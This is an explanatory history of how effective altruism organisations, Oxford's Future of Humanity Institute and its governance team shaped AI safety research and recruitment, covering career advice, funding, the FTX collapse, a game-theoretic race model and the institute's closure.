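In 2009 Toby Ord, who later wrote *The Precipice*, decided to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. He drew on ethicists such as Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries should give far more to people in poor ones. That November he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to highly cost-effective charities. Giving What We Can reports that 64 people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million, or about $330,000 each. When membership passed 1,000, Ord still described giving as a duty to the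 less fortunate (University of Oxford, *1000 people match Oxford philosopher’s ‘10% of future income’ charity pledge*, 2015). By March 2022 the organisation had more than 7,000 members and $2.5 billion in pledges (University of Oxford, 2022). Most of that was promised from future earnings, and members have actually given about $378 million.

One of Ord's talks persuaded Benjamin Todd to take the pledge. In July 2011 Todd and MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a career (40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years). According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism incorporated it as a charity the same year to house the other two organisations.

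A paper by MacAskill on "replaceability" inspired the name 80,000 Hours and much of its early advice. Someone who takes a job at an aid charity adds only the difference between their work and that of the next applicant. A banker who gives away half a salary adds nearly all of that money, because the next applicant would probably have kept it. 80,000 Hours therefore stressed "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. From about 2015 it favoured direct work on important problems instead. Replaceability matters less in a field as small as AI safety was, because there may be no next applicant.

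The Global Priorities Institute came last. It was a research group inside the university where philosophers and economists studied how to choose between problems, and MacAskill was a fellow. The movement already had close ties to FHI, where Ord worked. Sandberg describes an earlier Global Priorities Project that FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism ran together. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an FHI intern, published a paper on economic growth and existential risk through the Global Priorities Institute.

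### From poverty to AI

Effective altruists compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar or worker would increase those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good that the extra dollar or worker would do.

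The numbers below are invented to illustrate how someone worried about malaria could come to worry about AI. They are based on a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, a tenth of the probability Ord gave to an existential catastrophe from AI.

| | A tropical disease | Catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 80 million |
| Yearly spending on the problem | $4 billion | $10 million |
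| Share of the problem solved by doubling that spending | 10% | 1% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.025% | 10% |
| Share of the problem solved by the extra $1 million | 0.0025% | 0.1% |
| Expected lives saved | 250 | 80,000 |

In this example, the money does 320 times as much good when spent on AI, even though progress on AI is ten times harder and the calculation excludes people not yet born. Most of this advantage comes from neglectedness, which multiplies the good done by 400, while scale multiplies it by 8. The advantage therefore shrinks as spending on AI safety rises. If spending reached $1 billion a year, an extra $1 million would save an expected 800 lives, about three times as many as the same sum spent on the disease programme.

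Tractability is the weak point of this argument. Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not others and count the deaths, but nobody can run such a trial on ways to prevent the end of the world. If doubling the money solved 0.001% of the AI problem instead of 1%, the same million dollars would save 80 expected lives, fewer than it would save from the disease. In 2011 nobody could tell which percentage was closer to the truth, and it is still very hard to tell. The case for AI safety therefore relied on a guess, although effective altruism had started by demanding evidence from charities.

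The method also makes it easy to forget that work on a problem can make it worse. *Our mistakes*, by 80,000 Hours, describes a case in biology before 2019. One of the organisation's advisers was too relaxed about the risks of some research, and the person who took the advice published work that they later feared might help someone develop dangerous technology. AI safety has the same difficulty, since some of the people most worried about AI went on to found companies that build it.

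### How the advice worked

80,000 Hours published articles that ranked the world's problems and reviewed careers that might help. Readers could apply for a call with an adviser, who discussed their plans and introduced them to people in the field. The organisation also ran a job board and a podcast. From 2018 to early 2021, its staff drew up lists of candidates for employers. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 and back to London in 2019, partly because its senior staff preferred to live in Britain.

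| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 1,820 | 3,212 | 4,317 | 5,210 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 221,906 | 431,602 | 781,381 |

These figures, from 80,000 Hours, cover every problem it worked on, including pandemics and global health.

The advice could be wrong, and people could lose years by following it. In early 2018 several leading AI safety researchers told 80,000 Hours that anyone hoping to join them should be able to get into one of the world's top three doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours later relaxed this to the top ten, and admitted that some people it had advised in 2017 were following outdated recommendations. It thought a machine-learning degree would still leave them with good alternatives, which seems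 right.

Readers also seem to have thought 80,000 Hours favoured AI more strongly than it did. In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, a senior member of staff, informally polled committed effective altruists, who thought the organisation valued careers in AI, relative to other work for the long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff did. 80,000 Hours responded by publishing longer lists of problems and careers, and an interview in which Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher, raised doubts about the movement's focus on AI. It avoided simply telling people that most of them should work on something else, because an earlier article that played down earning to give had persuaded readers far more than intended.

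### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours counted the people who had changed career because of its work and scored each change. A typical change that scored 1 was someone taking the Giving What We Can pledge after reading 80,000 Hours' advice, and it valued this at about $7,000 in donations. It valued a change that scored 100 at more than $1 million. For 2017 it recorded 50 changes that scored 10, up from 19 the year before, as well as ten that scored 100 and one that scored 1,000. Technical AI safety was among the main fields people moved into.

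Every score depended on a guess about what the person would have done otherwise. If an adviser persuades a programmer to spend ten years on AI safety, but the programmer would have made the same move two years later anyway, the adviser has added only two years. The programmer can't observe what would have happened without the advice, and someone grateful for good advice may well overrate its effect.

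Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which helped fund 80,000 Hours, tested the scores by going back to some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the 2018 review. When she asked in more detail what would have happened without the advice, several gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the effect of the changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. Five of its top-scoring changes failed the stricter standard it then adopted. It had most overestimated its effect on people who already knew other effective altruists, because friends in the movement might have steered them the same way.

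Several organisations could also claim credit for the same person. *CEA's 2020 annual review*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, counts 3 strong, 19 moderate and 64 weak cases in which its support for local groups had influenced someone. One of the strong cases was a technical researcher who had attended more than twenty events and a retreat, then attended workshops and had coaching from 80,000 Hours. If the local group, the workshop organisers and the coach each claimed half the credit, their claims would add up to one and a half careers for one person.

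Critics of the 2017 review raised the old objection about replaceability. If an organisation had several good applicants for a job, 80,000 Hours had contributed only the difference between the person it sent and the runner-up. Todd replied that the best people might achieve many times more than others, and cited a survey in which employers in the movement put a very high value on extra staff. 80,000 Hours later conceded that it should have been more sceptical of that survey, partly because new recruits take up so much of senior colleagues' time.

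After the correction, 80,000 Hours reported 11 new "top plan changes" in its November 2020 review, along with 188 that met a looser standard. It also thought it had changed fewer careers in either 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. The disappointing results make the figures more believable, but outsiders can't check them because the case studies contain unpublished personal details.

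### From reading group to course

Student groups introduced many people to AI safety, but newcomers often struggled. At one casual Cambridge reading group on technical papers, people came once, couldn't follow the discussion and did not return, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas. In 2021 Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, started an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote the curriculum.

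That summer 168 people took the course in groups of about five, each with a facilitator. After an introduction to machine learning, they spent seven weeks doing about two hours of reading and a 90-minute discussion each week, and could finish with a four-week project. Jamie Bernardi, who had left a Cambridge audio company to study AI safety, ran the next round. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, he recalls needing four years to reach the front of the field and thinking others should have a quicker way in. The team founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to run the courses, and moved it to London the following year. BlueDot Impact says that more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses, which also cover AI governance and biosecurity.

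The organisers later looked up the 342 people they had offered places in 2022. Of these, 18 were working on AI safety when they applied and 123 were about two years later, an increase of 105. Of those 105 people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The organisers believed that most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each additional person in the field and at least £7,500 for each person it probably brought in. Even the higher figure is low compared with the cost of a doctorate, but it omits the value of the facilitators' time and depends on the organisers' judgement of people they had taught.

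Also in 2021, FHI moved to Trajan House, an Oxford office it shared with organisations from the effective altruism movement, which was recruiting people into AI safety.

### One movement's people, money and assumptions

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that AI safety had become an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined the community's careers advice, online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that recruitment and research reinforced each other. They imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and later realises that the same community is shaping what companies and governments think about AI.

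Cremer and Kemp had worried that researchers would avoid offending their funders. Ahmed and colleagues describe a problem that would remain even if every funder were generous. People who learned the subject from the same reading list may agree for that reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Funding also came from few sources. Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours more than $9.8 million up to March 2022, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, and also supported the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Global Priorities Institute.

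Co-authorship patterns are consistent with AI safety being a closed community. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased decisions by existing systems. But ethics researchers collaborated within their own field nearly as much as safety researchers did, so effective altruism can't fully explain the pattern. The study sorted papers by keywords and did not record who belonged to the movement.

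People in the field reply that nobody else was hiring. BlueDot Impact says that in 2021 its founders found "no courses, no career paths, and few people to talk to". Sandberg makes a similar point about FHI's early years, when academic funders wanted research with a track record and an obvious home in one discipline, and FHI's work had neither.

That reply holds for research on catastrophe but not for AI safety more broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as images that a system misreads because they differ from its training examples. Engineers did such work for a living without help from effective altruism. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that tying the field to existential risk shuts these people out. Their review omits the online forums where much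 of the movement's own research appears, so it is weak evidence of how large the movement's share of the work was.

The lack of other employers explains why effective altruists filled the posts, but it doesn't show that their assumptions were right. A student could discover AI safety through a campus group, choose a job with help from 80,000 Hours and do it on a grant from Open Philanthropy without meeting anyone whose job was to disagree. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions these researchers escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Hostile academic reviewers, for example, sometimes make correct criticisms.

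### The collapse of FTX

Effective altruism's most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His fortune paid for grants for AI safety research. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit.

80,000 Hours had profiled Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give and interviewed him on its podcast. 80,000 Hours (2023) wrote that it regretted this and felt "humbled". It removed most references to him from its website, tightened its checks on such profiles and used him as a cautionary tale in the new edition of its career guide. Advocates of earning to give had concentrated on what donors gave away, and the collapse forced them to say more about how donors made the money.

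The practical disruption lasted more than two years. Howie Lempel, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, left to run its parent charity during the crisis and did not return. 80,000 Hours had no permanent head until January 2024, when it appointed Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI. In April 2025 it separated from the parent charity, partly to protect its reputation.

The fraud at Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange reflects on the judgement of people who had vouched for him, some of whom were also asking the public to trust their estimates of remote risks. It has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

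Recruitment continued after the FTX scandal. Applications for advice from 80,000 Hours rose by 40% in 2023 and clicks on its job board by 81%. Those figures are a poor measure of the movement's standing, because 80,000 Hours was spending heavily on advertising at the time and ChatGPT had just made AI a popular subject. Ahmed and colleagues, who were critics of the community, observed that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were turning to it for solutions less than a year after FTX failed.

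## How did AI governance grow in Oxford, and why did it leave the university?

FHI's technical researchers were trying to work out how to build a powerful AI that people could still control. A solution would help only if the first developers of powerful AI used it, and developers who feared losing a race might skip it to save time. FHI therefore began to study the politics of AI as well as the engineering. By 2021 its governance team was the largest group in the institute, and the team left the university that year.

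### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.
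- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster.

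Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (*e* = 1), µ is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both begin with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. In the half of cases where it wins, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which takes away 0.005. The team therefore gains from the cut, and its rival has the same reason to make one. Each further cut gains less, because winning is worth less when the AI may fail. Once safety has fallen to 0.5, another cut of 0.01 would add 0.005 and take away 0.005, so both teams stop.

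This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team gains by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both kept complete safety. But a team that kept complete safety while its rival chose 0.5 would win only one race in eight. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of µ/(*en*), or 1 if that figure exceeds 1.

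The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster in other cases:

| Situation | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1, µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five bitter rivals (*n* = 5) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two less hostile teams (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two bitter rivals, skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

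Extra teams usually raise the risk, because a team with a small chance of winning seldom suffers from its own shortcuts. They can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With hostility *e* = 0.5 and importance of skill µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. Lower hostility always reduces the risk.

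The surprising result was that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. If two bitter rivals have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the other team could then catch up only by dropping every precaution and making disaster certain. A lead of 0.05 would leave a 95% chance of disaster.

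Armstrong and colleagues suggested that developers build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects, which is close to Hassabis's hope for a single careful laboratory. They also saw that secrecy about capabilities might hinder trust. Their result on information is the least reliable part of the model, because each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance, and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Their finding is probably a better guide to real companies, which watch one another for years.

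An experiment gives some support to the result on competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Their choices depended not only on their appetite for risk but also on early habits, the opponent's moves and the fear of falling behind. Players in a laboratory game risk far less than a company does, so the experiment supports the model's assumptions about psychology better than its numbers.

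The model is probably too optimistic in one respect, since every team in it knows exactly how much danger a shortcut adds. Real developers disagree about this. The team that most underestimates the danger will take the most shortcuts, which makes it more likely to win.

### Dafoe's programme

Armstrong and his colleagues had shown that rivals would gain from trusting one another, but not how they could build that trust. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program. In a talk that year, published on the EA Forum, he argued that superhuman AI in strategically important fields could destabilise international politics within decades. The group had almost a dozen people when he gave his 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*.

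Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out what the new field should study. He wanted researchers to ask whether the people who build and use AI have the incentives, time and support to do so for everyone's benefit. Without good institutions, he expected four kinds of catastrophe to become more likely:

- Rulers could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make totalitarian government very hard to overthrow.
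- Great powers could go to war, for instance because one feared that AI was about to give another a decisive advantage.
- Developers could build superhuman AI that does not share human values.
- Competition could wear away human values slowly, as people gave up what they cared about to keep up with rivals.

Alignment research could solve only the third of these, and even then a race could stop developers from using the solution. This is the best reason to think technical fixes would not be enough.

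Dafoe asked readers to imagine a laboratory that expects to develop superhuman abilities in persuasion or hacking within 6 to 24 months. Its leaders would need to know what to build first, how to make it safe and what arrangements would stop other companies and countries from racing them. He compared the research to planning a city, where someone must learn the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape), someone must understand the conflicts between residents and developers (politics), and someone must design a city worth building (ideal governance).

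Dafoe also wrote that the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. The race model supports the claim that they are necessary, but it is much more doubtful that they are sufficient. If nobody finds a method for alignment, an institution could only give researchers more time or stop developers from going ahead. His claim therefore holds only if the right institutions include some that can halt development, and those are among the hardest to create.

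Three other publications from these years were prominent:

- *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of an FHI workshop the year before. Its writers called for caution in publishing research because they expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible.
- Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) examined China's plan to lead the world in AI and corrected several common misconceptions about its rivalry with the United States. On an index that Ding constructed, China's capacity to develop AI was about half of America's.
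- In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise in advance to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. They argued that this would spread the benefits across humanity, and that the promise would cost companies little when they made it because such profits were unlikely.

The windfall clause could also make a race safer, because a company has less to fear from losing if the winner must share. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the race model and found that it lowers the enmity between teams to

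*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

where τ is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and *d* measures how bad the companies think the donation is, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If two bitter rivals pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, the enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. When both know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. If they value the donated money only 80% as much as their own, the chance is 45%.

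To persuade companies to sign, Bova and colleagues suggested that the clause take effect only once every competitor had joined. They also found that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. Enforcing the clause after a company has won is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Google let its promises to DeepMind lapse when it had far less to gain.

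The group also studied how rivals had tried to control earlier technologies. Dafoe and the historian Waqar Zaidi examined the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Dafoe also worked with Ben Garfinkel and others on "structured transparency", the use of technical tools to reveal one piece of information without revealing the rest. Such tools might ease the conflict between secrecy and trust in the race model. An inspector could perhaps confirm that a laboratory had run its safety tests without learning how good its AI was.

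### Forty people in Littlegate House

After the success of *Superintelligence*, FHI had enough money to expand, most of it from Open Philanthropy. Researchers could set up their own groups within the institute, such as one on biological risks. FHI often found job applicants too narrow, so in 2018 it began to train researchers itself. The Research Scholars Programme, under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave promising young researchers two years to learn and find a research subject. A scholarship scheme launched the same year funded doctoral students across Oxford, in fields from law to zoology.

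FHI peaked at about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg remembers standing-room-only meetings and desks in every corner of Littlegate House, FHI's office in central Oxford. FHI kept contracts short, partly because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. This let FHI take chances on unusual candidates but put off people who needed a secure job.

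In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. The freeze lasted, with occasional exceptions, until the institute closed. FHI also could not spend much of the money it already had.

### Two accounts of the quarrel

People at FHI blame the faculty's slowness and, in many cases, its hostility. Sandberg calls the last years a "gradual suffocation". One administrator invented a unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Jan Kulveit led a successful Covid forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered the money, but the project needed outside software engineers, and the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept. Kulveit blamed the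 pace at which universities handle grants, a milder charge than deliberate obstruction.

Several former staff say that relations worsened when Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Bostrom thought the faculty's habits came from centuries of teaching the same kind of philosophy, whereas FHI wanted to change direction quickly. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, attributed the tension to different standards, with philosophers earning respect through widely cited papers in prestigious journals and FHI valuing "cool ideas that could improve the world". As FHI expanded, it outgrew the faculty that housed it and came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

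Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI's research programmes before he ran CSER, thinks the institute brought much of the trouble on itself. He wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", often over matters unrelated to its intellectual independence. When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right process. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

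Later complaints were also about small things. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. Ough heard that FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill.

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom as a thinker but said he delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, against Cotton-Barratt's intentions, and Bostrom believes it set FHI back by about a year. Carla Zoe Cremer, the co-author of *Democratising Risk* and a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political environment, and that much of FHI's research was poor.

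Both accounts are probably true in part. Ó hÉigeartaigh left in 2015, so he is a better witness to how the trouble began than to the freeze. Sandberg, who sympathises with FHI, concedes that it did not put enough effort into university politics. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty with similar interests, was still open when FHI closed, so the faculty did not reject the whole subject. But careless paperwork is a weak reason to stop a well-funded institute from hiring for more than three years. Timpson declined to be interviewed, and the university answered detailed questions with a general statement, so the faculty's reasons remain unknown.

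### The governance team leaves

In 2021 the governance programme became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Outside the university it could hire and raise money freely, but it lost the Oxford name. FHI's senior staff also discussed leaving, or moving to the physics faculty or a college, but they valued the connection with Oxford and were slow to give it up. Bostrom later told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

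Dafoe moved to DeepMind, and Garfinkel took over as GovAI's director. By the end of 2023 people who had worked with the programme held posts in several of the places it had studied:

- Miles Brundage, the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, worked at OpenAI.
- Jade Leung, one of the programme's first researchers, had gone to OpenAI and then to the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce.
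- Helen Toner, a former research affiliate, had helped to build the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington, and had served on OpenAI's board.

GovAI itself also grew, and in July 2023 some of its researchers helped to write a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models.

These moves gave a small Oxford group unusual influence over how companies and governments thought about AI. They also created a conflict of interest, since a researcher who might want a job at a laboratory has a reason to criticize it less. The conflict was hard to avoid because laboratories and governments were hiring from the few people who knew the subject.

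### The end of FHI

By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to the size it was five years earlier. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was 23. He had learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to release it. In the email he wrote that black people were "more stupid" than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the statement. He said he had apologised within a day of sending it. He now apologised again and called the email disgusting, but said that whether genes contributed to differences between groups in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Some of FHI's own staff thought the apology made matters worse.

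The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who came to collect his computer.

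FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had not influenced the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. Within four months it announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the philosophy faculty, with an entirely different staff.

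## Who paid for the Oxford and Cambridge work?

For its first decade, FHI had about £400,000 a year, mainly from James Martin's gift to Oxford. From 2015, nearly all its new money came from American technology fortunes, and its average yearly funding rose to about £2 million. In its last years it had grants it could not spend, and it did not close for lack of money. The Cambridge centres had a wider mix of donors, and their largest grant came from a British charity, the Leverhulme Trust.

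The biggest American donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn. Sandberg records FHI's main grants up to 2018, and the funders publish most of the others.

| Donor | Recipient | Year | Sum | Purpose |
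|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | FHI | 2006–12 | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| James Martin's school at Oxford | FHI | 2012–14 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | FHI | 2013–16 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private donors | FHI | Before 2016 | £0.76m | Gifts from a few individuals |
| Future of Life Institute | FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8m | AI safety |
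| Leverhulme Trust | CFI | 2015 | £10m over ten years | New centre at four universities |
| European Research Council | FHI | By 2017 | €2m | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2017 | £1.6m | Reserves and junior staff |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2018 | Up to £13.4m | AI, biosecurity, strategy and training |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2020–21 | $5.6m | Doctoral students and research scholars |
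| Open Philanthropy | GovAI | 2020 | $0.45m | Visiting researchers |
| Open Philanthropy | GovAI | 2021 | $2.5m | Research and training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | GovAI and CSER | By mid-2022 | Over $0.8m | Support for both groups |
| FTX Future Fund | Longview Philanthropy, London | 2022 | $15m | Grants to other groups |
| FTX Future Fund | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | 2022 | $13.9m | Conferences, student groups and websites |
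| FTX Future Fund | Two Cambridge researchers | 2022 | $0.54m | A study of AI oversight and a book |
| Open Philanthropy | Existential Risk Alliance, Cambridge | 2023 | £0.66m | Student fellowships |
| Future of Life Institute | CSER | By 2023 | $1m | Research and a director's post |
| Open Philanthropy | GovAI | 2023 | $3m | General support |

### Before and after 2015

Sandberg's figures for FHI's first eleven years add up to about £4.2m, or £380,000 a year. The Oxford Martin School gave 60%, and Amlin and private donors gave about 20% each. The total leaves out the European Union's grant for research on human enhancement, so FHI's income was somewhat higher.

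Grants to FHI from 2015 onwards total about £18.6m at the exchange rates of the time, counting only what Open Philanthropy actually committed. That averages about £2.1m a year over the nine years to the end of 2023, more than five times the earlier rate. American donors gave about 92% and the European Research Council gave the rest. Open Philanthropy made eight grants worth $20.4m in total.

FHI had received technology money before Open Philanthropy's, since Martin had made his fortune in information technology. But Martin gave more than £70m to the university, and his school passed less than 4% of it to FHI, whereas Open Philanthropy chose FHI directly.

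Adding the grants made to the Cambridge centres and GovAI since 2015 brings the total to about £35m and lowers the American donors' share to around two-thirds. That total excludes Tallinn's founding gift to CSER, which the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* calls "generous", and the Templeton World Charity Foundation's funding for two projects there.

In the 2014 Budget the British government promised £42m over five years for the Alan Turing Institute, a new national centre for data science that later took on AI. That was £8.4m a year, more than twenty times FHI's early income. In 2018, Open Philanthropy's award to FHI allowed for up to £4.5m a year, over half the annual sum promised to the Turing Institute. In 2023 the government gave its new AI taskforce £100m, about six times the total Open Philanthropy had given FHI.

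### What the early money allowed

Martin's school gave FHI a fair amount of freedom. The institute's job was to scan for long-term problems, and the school's director, Ian Goldin, wanted researchers to be able to explain how their work could make a difference. The school would then pay to take useful results to governments.

Its second grant funded a programme that led to research nobody at FHI had planned. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who worked on the programme, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk from automation. They had estimated only which jobs machines might be able to do, but newspapers often took the figure as a forecast that the jobs would disappear.

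FHI's tiny staff spent much of their time seeking academic respectability. Between November 2005 and July 2007, they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books, some of them mainly to satisfy funders.

Amlin's funding took FHI far from its usual subject. Insurers estimate the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes with a few models that the whole industry shares. When they all rely on the same model, one mistake can hurt every company at once, much as bad mortgage models hurt the banks in 2007 and 2008. In 2015, FHI and Amlin produced a system for scoring this risk. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but "not a natural fit", and another Oxford institute took it over.

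### Reserves, then expansion

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants were the first large sum specifically for AI safety research, and Elon Musk paid for most of them. Open Philanthropy's first big grant to FHI came two years later and was meant to build up FHI's reserves. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI then spent about £1m a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly. The new grant raised its unrestricted reserves from £327,000, enough for four months, to £1.327m, enough for sixteen.

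With four months' reserves, FHI could offer someone a job only if a pending grant application succeeded, and good candidates might not wait. Sixteen months' reserves allowed it to make firm offers and pay researchers between grants. CSER had no comparable reserves in 2016, when all its early grants were due to run out within two years.

Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about FHI, which it thought gave junior researchers too little supervision and was weak in machine learning. Much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose salary other donors already covered, so extra money might bring diminishing returns.

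Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy nevertheless offered FHI over eight times as much. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes awards of up to £13.4m over three years, with the largest parts for Owen Cotton-Barratt's training programme, research on biological risks and the governance team. This partly addressed the worry about Bostrom, because the money mostly paid for groups that other people led.

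The £13.4m was the maximum Open Philanthropy might give. By January 2021 it had committed $12.3m, roughly 70% of that, and the rest depended on successful hiring. The philosophy faculty had already frozen FHI's hiring. Sandberg says a large part of the grant went unspent, and blames the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to process new staff. Open Philanthropy probably never paid out some of that money.

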